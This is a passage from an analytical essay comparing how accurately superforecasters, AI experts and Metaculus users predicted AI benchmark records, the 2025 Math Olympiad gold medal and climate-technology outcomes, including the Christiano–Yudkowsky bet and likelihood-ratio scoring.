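These chances would all be 5% if the Metaculus forecast had matched the forecasters' at the upper end of the range. The AI experts' median on MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. But their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%, and that small difference made his chance of a surprise half theirs. He attributed the difference to practice, since inexperienced forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow.

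The method is a sensible way to find forecasts that later news has made doubtful. Metaculus users had an extra year of information, including GPT-4's scores, and the method applies the same comparison to both XPT groups. But it measures agreement with Metaculus, so it can't show that either group was less accurate than Metaculus. It also favors whichever group expected faster progress, because both groups had lower medians than Metaculus on both tests.

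Later forecasts aren't always more accurate, either. For the June 2023 MATH record, Metaculus ended with a median of 76.3% and a middle half from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was below that range and closer to the July 2022 median of 74%. Forecasters may have expected the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues published in May to count, if they were still updating then. Metaculus' final median for state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset was 86.6%, almost exactly right, but anyone forecasting after March could look up GPT-4's score.

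The January 2025 record of 94.8% on Barnett's question fits with Metaculus's 88.9% for six months earlier without confirming it.

Steinhardt also placed the experts above the superforecasters because of their forecasts in the first stage of the XPT, around July 2022. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH record above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just reached 50.3%, so they were 95% confident that the record would rise by less than five points in two years. The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt acknowledged that the experts may have heard about Minerva in time, while some superforecasters may have run out of time to revise. But the experts were also more accurate when the Forecasting Research Institute scored both groups on actual outcomes in 2025.

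## The 2022 tournament's benchmark forecasts, scored in 2025

Hypermind and Metaculus took forecasts from anyone who signed up. The XPT sorted its participants into superforecasters and experts beforehand and gave both groups the same questions over the same months, so it is the most direct test of whether knowing about AI helped. Forecasting ended on October 31, 2022, four months after Minerva was announced and a month before ChatGPT was released.

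### Stages, teams and prizes

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The institute then put them into online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides debated the questions again before everyone submitted new forecasts. Participants still forecast individually, so nobody had to accept a team's view. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

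The tournament had 59 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen. The institute also gives a total of 172, presumably because many questions covered several dates. The MATH and MMLU questions, for example, covered the best score in 2024 and in 2030.

The institute paid people for accuracy and for written arguments that made other participants more accurate. For long-run questions, such as those about the year 2100, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It didn't need this for the 2024 benchmark questions, because the scores would be public in about two years.

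### Who took part

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but Hadshar swaps the two numbers. The institute's 2023 report on the tournament lists 80 experts: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate.

The dropout figures confirm this. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the published version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed all four stages. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, matching the rates cited in discussions of the tournament at the time. If the starting numbers were reversed, the rates would be 10% and 56%.

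To find experts, the institute wrote to university departments, AI labs and organizations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the institute offered places to those it thought best qualified. The AI experts therefore had relevant credentials, but the group included only people who had heard about a tournament on existential risk and wanted to take part.

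The tournament included 32 AI experts, but fewer than ten of them answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. Twenty-three answered a survey after the tournament, so many more were still willing to respond at the end. The published summary of the results doesn't give the number who answered the questions on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but it was below ten if these questions were as unpopular as the ones about advanced AI.

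### The three benchmark results

The Forecasting Research Institute published these probabilities for the actual results in 2025:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 12.2% | 30.0% | 2.5 |

The overall averages of 9.7% and 24.6% are lower because they include the Olympiad gold medal, which both groups thought less likely than any of these.

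For MATH, the forecasts can also be compared with the actual scores. In *AI forecasting two years in*, the AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The record on Barnett's question at the end of that year was 94.8%, which was 15 points above their median and almost exactly at their 95th percentile.

The superforecasters' final numbers for MATH were lower, and Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus shows roughly where they were. Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a record above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been above the Metaculus median of 88.9%. It must also have been below the experts' corresponding figure of 95%, because Metaculus gave a lower chance of a record above that. Steinhardt adds that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was wider for the superforecasters than for the experts, so the superforecasters'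 median was below 80%.

By the same method, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MMLU was about 90%, meaning they gave only a 5% chance that the record would pass that level. The experts' 95th percentile was somewhat higher. Less than five months after the tournament closed, GPT-4 raised the record to within about four points of the superforecasters' figure, with 21 months of the forecast period left.

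Accounts of the tournament differ on the date these forecasts were for, but the end of 2024 is more likely than mid-2025. Steinhardt says that the questions were about 2024 and 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares the tournament's climate forecasts with figures for 2024. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* also quotes a related question, on the efficiency of AI training, with the dates "the end of 2024, 2030". The institute describes the 38 scored questions as resolved by mid-2025, which could mean that the benchmark questions were about scores at that time. But mid-2025 was probably the cutoff for including a question in the analysis, and the Olympiad result came in that July. If the later date applied to MATH, both groups missed by at least as much, because a record score can't fall.

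### Reading a probability off a distribution

A benchmark score can take almost any value, so the chance a forecaster gave to a record of exactly 94.8% is tiny and uninformative. Analysts usually use the chance the forecaster gave to a record at least that high. Forecasters state a few percentiles, and the analyst draws a curve through them. If someone gives a 50% chance to a record above 80% and a 5% chance to one above 95%, a straight line between these points gives a 27.5% chance to a record above 87.5%, the midpoint.

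The institute's figures for the three benchmarks are probably the chances that forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, a result exactly at a forecaster's median gives a figure of 50%, and a well-calibrated forecaster's figures average 50% over many questions. A forecaster who was certain that the record would be at least 94.8% would get a figure of 100%, but would have expected a higher record than the actual one.

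On this reading, the experts hardly missed on QuALITY. Their 43.5% means the result was only slightly above the middle of their expectations, while for the superforecasters it was at about the 80th percentile.

If the three questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the experts about 12% of the time, and as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time. For such a forecaster, each figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that the three add up to s or less is s³/6 (for s up to 1). The experts' figures add up to 0.899 and the superforecasters' to 0.366. But all three tests measure language models, and a few strong models could raise all three records together. That makes three high results in a row less surprising, so this calculation overstates the evidence against the superforecasters.

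The MATH figures are harder to explain. A group with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95% should have given about a 5% chance to a record of 94.8% or more, but the institute reports 21.4%. With linear interpolation between the two percentiles, a 21.4% chance corresponds to a record of only 89% or 90%. The institute may have accepted a lower score than Metaculus did, which could explain the difference.

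It also averaged the experts' individual probabilities, which can give a very different answer from reading a probability off their median forecasts. If four out of five experts gave the result a 3% chance and the fifth gave it 95%, the average would be 21.4%, even though four of the five thought the result very unlikely. With so few experts, one bold forecaster could account for much of the experts' lead on a question.

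The experts were still more accurate on MATH if the averages are ignored, because their median and 95th percentile were both closer to the result than the superforecasters'. But the size of their lead is less certain than a figure like 21.4% implies.

### The first-stage forecasts and Minerva

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was 55%. That looks far too low given Minerva's score, but it was generous for anyone who thought the record was still 6.9%, since it allowed for a rise of 48 points in two and a half years. Most likely, many of the superforecasters didn't know about Minerva's score.

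Not everyone who followed the subject had predicted Minerva, either. In the discussion under *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset*, someone who had publicly predicted when AI would reach that level said, when asked about Minerva, that they had "updated significantly". The AI experts in the XPT may have been no better at predicting Minerva, and may simply have read about it sooner.

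By October the superforecasters had taken the news into account and raised their 95th percentile for MATH from 55% to somewhere between 89% and 95%. In one rationale, a forecaster cited Steinhardt's review of the failed 2021 forecasts and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

The institute's 2025 figures almost certainly come from these later forecasts, because a group that gave only a 5% chance to a record above 55% would have given far less than 9.3% to one in the nineties. So the superforecasters' late discovery of Minerva explains their very low first forecasts, but it can't directly explain why they were still behind in the final scores.

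The results on the other two tests are also evidence against this explanation. Minerva didn't set a record on MMLU. If the experts had been ahead only because they knew about Minerva, their lead should have been largest on MATH. Instead, it was largest on MMLU as a ratio and on QuALITY in percentage points, at 23 points compared with 12 on MATH.

Some experts may have had other early news, since people who work on AI are more likely than other forecasters to hear about unreleased models. One participant who had heard about GPT-4 didn't answer the MMLU question, but others who had heard about it may have. Even a rumor that the next model was very good would have helped. The group of experts was small, so two or three well-informed people could have moved the median. This would explain the especially large ratio on MMLU, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

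### After four months of discussion

The experts' advantage probably didn't come from facts that the superforecasters lacked, because discussion should have removed an advantage of that kind. The experts could have told their teammates what they knew, and the prizes gave them a reason to. The superforecasters did take in the news about Minerva, which anyone could check. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over the four months. Their finding is about threats to humanity, where the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The disagreement also persisted in the benchmark forecasts, where the AI experts still expected faster progress at the end.

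In their written arguments about when advanced AI would arrive, teams that expected it sooner pointed to recent progress, which had been faster than people predicted. Others replied that this put too much weight on the last few years and too little on the longer history. Both sides could agree on every benchmark score published so far and still disagree about how much weight to give recent progress. A superforecaster who had learned from other subjects that dramatic trends usually slow down had good reason to be cautious, but on these three tests that caution led to forecasts that were too low.

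The superforecasters' estimates also converged during the tournament, while the AI experts' diverged. The spread of estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among experts. The spread on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare that human-level AI existed shrank by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts, though only five experts answered, so a single expert's change of mind could have caused the increase. These figures don't support Hadshar's suggestion that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts, but they don't prove the opposite either, since people may also converge because they have heard the same good arguments.

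The tournament's design may have made it hard for participants to persuade each other. It drew on the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between, but XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. Karger and colleagues concede, in a passage that *Deep Analysis* quotes, that this may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily in private and when they haven't already committed themselves in public.

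One participant recalled that people had been working for months by the time the two sides met, and that the later stages, unlike the first team stage, didn't require anyone to post on the forum. Another doubted that comment threads could settle questions this complicated and had wanted to set up calls. So the gap that remained in October came partly from a real difference of judgment and partly from the lack of a full debate, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

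### Who signed up and who stayed

The experts' lead may also have come from which experts took part. According to the institute's 2023 report, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes the risks of advanced AI seriously. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. These figures cover experts in every field, but someone who gives dozens of hours to a tournament about existential risk, and isn't already a keen forecaster, is probably more worried about AI than the average researcher, and people who worry about AI usually expect it to improve quickly.

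This kind of selection doesn't make the forecasts any less accurate, but it limits what we can conclude from the result about AI experts in general. A random sample of machine-learning researchers might have given much lower numbers, as Steinhardt had thought most of his colleagues would in 2021. The XPT experts were more accurate than the superforecasters because they gave higher probabilities to what happened. That could be because they knew more about language models, or because the tournament attracted experts who already believed in fast progress. The two groups differed in both respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

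Dropout could have had a similar effect, since about half of the experts left before the end. Suppose that nine AI experts had forecast MATH scores of 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 90%. Their median would be 70%. If the four with the lowest forecasts then left, the median of the other five would be 80%, even though nobody had changed their forecast.

That example assumes that all the skeptics left and everyone else stayed, and there is no particular reason to think this happened. The timing also counts against dropout as the main explanation, at least on MATH, because the experts' forecasts were already much higher than the superforecasters' in the first stage, before months of work had driven people away. Minerva complicates this comparison too, because the superforecasters' first forecasts were so low for a reason unrelated to dropout. According to the published paper, some of its analyses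 include people who left early, which would reduce any distortion.

Nobody has published a comparison of the forecasts that experts who stayed and experts who left made on these three questions. The institute has released anonymized tournament data, so someone could probably make one. If the AI experts who left had forecast much lower scores than those who stayed, dropout would be a more serious explanation.

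### Equal accuracy on 38 questions

AI experts forecast the benchmarks more accurately than the other groups of participants did. Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, however, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The questions had answers in dollars, tonnes and percentage points, so the institute put accuracy on a common scale of standard deviations, which measure how much forecasters typically differ from one another. On a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median is at the 57th percentile. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the superforecasters and the experts were close to each other and far ahead of the public.

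This doesn't contradict the AI result, because the benchmark and Olympiad questions were only 4 of the 38, so even a large advantage on them could have little effect on the total. If the experts had led by one standard deviation on those four and tied on the other 34, their overall lead would have been 4/38, or about 0.11 standard deviations.

The "domain experts" in the total also vary by question. They are AI experts on AI questions and climate experts on climate questions, such as the price of hydrogen, on which they were further off than the superforecasters. The overall tie is therefore evidence against the idea that knowing a field generally makes people better at short-run forecasts about it, but it doesn't mean that AI experts and superforecasters were equally good at forecasting AI.

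The overall scores also don't show who was right about the dangers of AI. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. So few of the questions were about AI that this result couldn't show whether the people most worried about AI were also better at forecasting its progress.

Individual participants of both kinds failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is hard to beat on such questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the medians beat predicting no change, but no evidence that they beat extending the trend.

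In July 2022, a forecast that the MATH record would stay at 50.3% would have been 44 points too low. Extending the trend would have been much more accurate, but only for a forecaster who knew about Minerva. The record had risen by an average of about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark's release, and at that rate it would have reached 100% before the end of 2023. A forecast of 100% for the end of 2024 would have been 5 points too high, while the AI experts' median was 15 points too low.

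In the middle of June 2022, the published MATH record was still 6.9%, the same as when the benchmark came out. With no improvement to extrapolate, both simple methods would have given a forecast of 6.9% for 2024.

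## The International Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

The fourth AI question to resolve in the tournament was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The experts' lead on this question was 3.7 to 1, slightly larger than on any of the three benchmarks.

### What happened in July 2025

Contestants write proofs for six problems, together worth 42 points, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About half of contestants receive medals, and roughly 8% receive gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The score needed for gold varies from year to year. Reaching it usually takes five full solutions, but four are sometimes enough.

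In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). They didn't work under contest conditions, though, because people first had to translate the problems into formal languages and the systems needed two to three days of computation.

A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points, just enough for gold. It worked directly from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and finished within the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Willison (2025) noted that both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6.

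The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but didn't check the system that produced them. OpenAI's graders were former Olympiad medalists, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), Willison quotes the company's announcement that the model had no tools or internet access.

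No AI won a medal, because medals go to students. The Forecasting Research Institute counted gold-level performance as settling the question, which seems fair. The answer would be the same if only Google's officially graded result counted.

One of the stricter questions, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), requires a system that anyone can download, so the July results didn't settle it. After those results, Metaculus estimated that an open-source system would win gold in August 2026.

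### The forecasts

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Late 2021 | About 8%, for an open-source AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median year for a gold medal was reportedly about 2035, and the experts' about 2030. The Metaculus median in late 2021 was 2039. Minerva doesn't seem to have changed it much, since a reader of Steinhardt's July 2022 review of the Hypermind contest remarked on how little the date had shifted.

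The Metaculus figure of 8% probably understates what its users thought AI would be able to do. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that whoever solved the problem was unlikely to release the system openly.

The XPT's forecasters had one fewer Olympiad left to consider than Christiano and Yudkowsky did, because the 2022 contest was over by the time the tournament closed. But they had also seen a year of rapid AI progress in mathematics. The superforecasters' probability of gold was still less than a third of Christiano's, and Christiano was the skeptic in his argument with Yudkowsky.

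### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI, and they had long disagreed about how smoothly it would arrive. Christiano expected a gradual build-up with large economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would resolve soon and on which their predictions differed, and chose the Olympiad.

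Christiano's first estimate for an AI winning gold in 2024 was around 1%. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% by the end of 2025, in reply to a reader who had cited the Metaculus figure of 8%. Christiano then raised his estimate for 2024 to about 2% and gave less than 4% by the end of 2025. Later he considered how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do in each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020. He thought gold looked unlikely in four and tough but possible in another four, and he could imagine a machine managing it in the other two. Gold looked much easier than he had expected, mainly because solving four problems had been enough for it more often than he remembered. He doubled his estimate for the end of 2025 to 8%.

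Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the final terms, which required an AI built before the contest to reach gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems. The Grand Challenge also required open-source software, but neither Christiano nor Eliezer Yudkowsky cared about that. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6 in most years. He put the chance of a bronze or silver medal at about 20% and said neither would change his views.

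The phrase "end of 2025", used early in the discussion, later caused some confusion. Christiano explained that he had meant an AI that already existed when the contest took place, in a comment reproduced in the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved to yes after the July 2025 results, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

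### The credit from a single event

The usual way to compare two forecasters on one event is to divide the probability that one gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave. This is the likelihood ratio. Its base-2 logarithm is a number of bits, and each bit doubles the odds in favor of the more accurate forecaster. For the XPT's two groups, it is

8.6% / 2.3% ≈ 3.7, or about 1.9 bits.

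Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI would now give the experts a 79% chance. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's (16% against 8%), which is one bit of evidence in his favor, the credit Christiano had promised in advance.

If no AI had reached gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have gained only a factor of 97.7/91.4 ≈ 1.07, or 0.1 bits, far less than they lost when one did. Christiano calculated that he would gain an eighth of a bit from Yudkowsky in that case. A forecaster gets almost nothing for correctly doubting an event that the other forecaster also thought unlikely.

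The comparison therefore depended heavily on whether gold came in 2025 or a year later, which was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. One reader of the difficulty ratings calculated that five problems this easy hadn't appeared together in 20 years. On a harder exam, the same models might have missed gold, which would have turned the experts' 1.9-bit lead into a 0.1-bit lead for the superforecasters. Luck had gone the other way in 2024, when DeepMind missed gold by one point, though its systems had taken far longer than the rules of the bet allowed.

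Christiano first wrote that if he lost, Yudkowsky's opinion should get twice the weight of his own in an average of the two. A reader objected that this was far too strong, given how little time either of them had spent on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. The ratio of 2 between their forecasts is correct, but both forecasts were rough guesses, so they are weak evidence about the two men's larger theories. The XPT participants had more time, but they also had dozens of other questions to answer.

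### Two ways to reach 8.6%

We also can't tell from the 1.9 bits why the experts gave the higher number. Suppose one forecaster multiplies the superforecasters' odds on every AI milestone by four, which raises Olympiad gold from 2.3% to 8.6%. Another has studied mathematical AI and raises only this forecast, also to 8.6%. Both earn 1.9 bits on this event, although the first has a general lean toward faster progress and the second has discrimination, meaning an ability to tell which milestones are more likely.

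One reader who replied to Christiano's post put the chance of gold at 30%. When asked why, the reader gave no argument about mathematics and said it was "just an intuition that it will be easier than most think". This forecast beat the XPT's experts by 1.8 bits, almost as much as the experts beat the superforecasters.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a similar prediction from 2020 by the AI researcher Christian Szegedy. He argued that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. His listeners thought he was joking, since the prediction rested on two data points, but the date now looks conservative. Szegedy did give a reason, though the same reasoning would have predicted fast progress on almost any difficult game or puzzle.

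A milestone that wasn't reached could distinguish between the two forecasters if they had given it a reasonably high probability. If the superforecasters give another achievement a 20% chance, the forecaster who multiplies all odds by four says 50%, and the specialist stays at 20%. If it doesn't happen, the specialist gains a factor of 80/50 = 1.6, or 0.68 bits, over the other forecaster. With three such failures, the first forecaster would lose more than the whole gain from the Olympiad. With milestones as improbable as Olympiad gold seemed in 2022, it would take about twenty failures to lose that much.

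### Reasons written in advance

Written reasons are another way to tell whether a forecaster knew something or was only leaning one way. In 2021, Yudkowsky explained that he thought theorem-proving could improve a lot with more effort, and that it might be missing one key idea, as Go had been before DeepMind's AlphaGo. He said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 followed by gold in 2024.

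That nearly describes DeepMind's specialized systems, which were one point short of gold in 2024. It fits the gold medals less well, because those came from general language models writing ordinary prose. Google did give its model extra training on theorem-proving data, along with a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. But OpenAI stressed in its announcement that its method was not made narrowly for the task.

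Yudkowsky also wrote, more generally, that people who say something won't happen within four years are right in most years, and that they keep saying it until shortly before it happens. He doubted that anyone could reliably rule things out more than about two years ahead. This argument requires no knowledge of mathematics, and it is a reason to give more probability to surprises of every kind. Those include unexpected delays, so it doesn't quite amount to expecting faster progress.

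Christiano lost the bet, but some of his reasoning was right. He expected that if DeepMind or OpenAI made a serious attempt, an early success would bring publicity and lead to a larger effort. He also thought there was a good chance that one of the four contests would be unusually easy for a machine, and that most of the probability of gold came from this possibility. Both things happened, if Epoch AI is right that the 2025 exam was unusually easy. Studying past exams had also led him to raise his forecast from 4% to 8%, which improved his score by one bit, the same amount by which he lost to Yudkowsky.

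Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem also did well. One reader thought an AI was more likely to solve that problem than to win gold, because mechanical methods can solve some problems that students can't. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought gold was much more likely, since existing software could probably handle most geometry problems and the easier combinatorics problems might soon follow. Christiano thought gold was twice as likely as solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 both models reached gold without solving problem 6. He had also guessed that an AI that won gold would have only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He suspected Yudkowsky would say 50% or more, but Yudkowsky never gave a number, so Christiano gets no credit against him for this.

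The two men also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Christiano could win some credit too. Yudkowsky suggested the world economy doubling within four years before advanced AI ended the world as we know it, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth but didn't expect the other two either. They found no clear disagreement of this kind that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky's doubts about rapid growth show that he didn't expect everything to happen sooner than Christiano did, but it is too early to tell whether he was right to treat mathematics differently from the economy.

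The available evidence suggests more that the XPT's experts expected faster AI progress in general than that they knew which milestones would come first. Hadshar reports that their median date for advanced AI was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts also gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that human-level AI exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the experts will gain another 3.2 bits over the superforecasters, again without showing that they knew the order of the milestones. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will regain about 0.1 bits.

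## Questions on which progress was slower than forecast

AI went further than either XPT group thought likely on all four outcomes scored in 2025, so any group with higher forecasts was going to look more accurate. The experts may have expected fast progress everywhere, or they may have been able to tell where it would be fast. Questions on which progress was slower than forecast are the best way to distinguish these explanations, because the experts should have lost accuracy on them if they expected fast progress everywhere, but little or none if they could tell the questions apart.

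When two groups give different medians, the higher one is closer to the result if the result is above the midpoint between them, and the lower one if it is below.

On the four AI outcomes, the experts' average probability was about 15 points higher than the superforecasters'. If the experts had also been 15 points higher on AI milestones that nobody reached, the whole difference would have come from a general tendency to give AI milestones higher probabilities. If both groups had instead given the unreached milestones the same average probability, the experts would have been better at distinguishing them from the reached ones, with a gap between their average probabilities for the two kinds 15 points wider than the superforecasters'.

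Comparing the groups' accuracy on the slow questions alone is not enough, because pessimists will do well on any set of questions picked afterwards for slow progress. A group that leans toward forecasting fast progress can lose slightly on the slow questions and still be able to tell them apart from the fast ones. The relevant test is whether the gap between the groups shrinks on the slow questions.

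### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The tournament's clearest disappointments were in climate technology. Green hydrogen is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians and results for 2024:

| | Superforecasters | Climate experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
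| CO₂ captured from air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both questions, and their forecasts were further off on both. For hydrogen, where a lower price means faster progress, the experts' forecast was $4.00 too low and the superforecasters' was $3.00 too low. The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

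Neither result was close to favoring the experts. For their median to be closer than the superforecasters', hydrogen would have had to cost less than $4.00 per kilogram, or capture to exceed 0.46 million tonnes. The price of hydrogen depends a lot on where it is made. Columbia Business School gives a range of about $4 to $12 per kilogram, which it attributes to the early state of the technology and the differing cost of renewable electricity. No price in that range would have favored the experts, whose median of $3.50 was below all of it and not far above the $1 to $3 that ordinary hydrogen from fossil fuels costs.

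This is consistent with the experts leaning optimistic, but two questions are not much evidence. If a coin toss decided which group was more optimistic on each question, the experts would be more optimistic on both a quarter of the time. The questions are also related, since anything that held back investment in green technology would have slowed progress on both. Only nine climate experts entered the tournament, and if they dropped out at the same rate as the other experts, the medians may come from four or five people.

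The bigger problem is that climate experts made the hydrogen forecasts, so those forecasts can't show whether the AI experts could tell which AI questions would see fast progress and which would see slow progress. At most, the climate results show that experts may be too optimistic about progress in their own field. Even that is uncertain, because a climate expert may know little about the cost of making hydrogen.

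The results are more informative about the superforecasters, who forecast both fields. They underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen and carbon capture, so their low AI forecasts didn't come from a habit of expecting too little from every technology. They seem to have expected moderate progress in both fields, when AI was about to speed up and hydrogen and carbon capture were hardly moving.

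### Spending on the largest training run

A question about AI itself on which progress was slower than forecast would be a much better test. The XPT had three questions about AI progress that didn't involve benchmark scores, with forecasts for the end of 2024. They covered the cost of the largest training run, the price of computing power and the efficiency of training image-recognition programs.

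It isn't clear whether the Forecasting Research Institute scored these three questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that resolved by mid-2025, so a deadline at the end of 2024 wouldn't have ruled them out. The institute lists "other AI progress indicators" among the resolved questions, but that could refer to the Olympiad question alone, and its summary gives no results for the three.

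However, Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, unofficially checked the forecasts against later estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Because only five or six AI experts answered each question, compared with about 31 superforecasters, Hadshar combined experts from every field into groups of 14 to 21. About a third of these experts specialized in neither AI nor existential risk, so the groups' medians are a poor guide to what the AI experts thought.

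The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the combined experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI has made two estimates of the computing cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022: $43 million and $50 million. As *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* points out, if either estimate is right, GPT-4 had already cost more in 2022 than the superforecasters forecast for 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run of 2023 was $61 million, which would have passed the experts' median a year early. The 2024 figure can't be lower than the cost of an earlier run, so spending grew faster than both groups forecast, and the experts were closer.

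Epoch AI estimated that spending on the largest runs was growing by 34% to 91% a year. At those rates, spending of $61 million in 2023 would have grown to between $82 million and $117 million in 2024, above the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million.

Forecasters gave several reasons for expecting so little. Some wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or to a shortage of text to train on. One team concluded from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than that model. Another suggested that companies had been spending to show off and would soon spend more sensibly.

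Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. The experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts during the tournament, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. If the experts knew something specific about spending, they either failed to explain it or didn't trust it enough to keep their forecasts high.

One commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's personal assessment of the same forecasts, was baffled that they were so low. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing power, and GPT-3 had since shown that larger models worked. Another commenter replied that the forecasters had worked before ChatGPT and before any solid information about GPT-4, so their numbers were "still low, but not ridiculous". That is fair to the median, since GPT-4's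 cost was secret, but a 95th percentile of $70 million is harder to defend.

Higher forecasts were not always more accurate on this question, though. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report in 2020 on when there would be enough computing power to build AI that transforms the economy. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022. Cotra considered it likely that companies had secretly trained models several times more expensive than the ones they released, in which case her numbers could still be right. If they had not, her forecasts were too high, even though the superforecasters underestimated spending soon afterward.

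### The price of computing

The second question was about the lowest price of a processor able to do a billion calculations per second. Hadshar converted the answers into the number of calculations a dollar buys over a chip's working life. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17, and the top of their 90% range was 1.5 × 10^18. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was 4.2 × 10^18, six times the median and nearly three times the top of the range.

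Computing power was getting cheaper quite slowly, although this question looks like another case of unexpectedly fast progress. According to Epoch AI, the best chips improved by about 26% a year in calculations per dollar. Someone who knew the correct price in 2022 and predicted no change until 2024 would have been off by a factor of only about 1.6.

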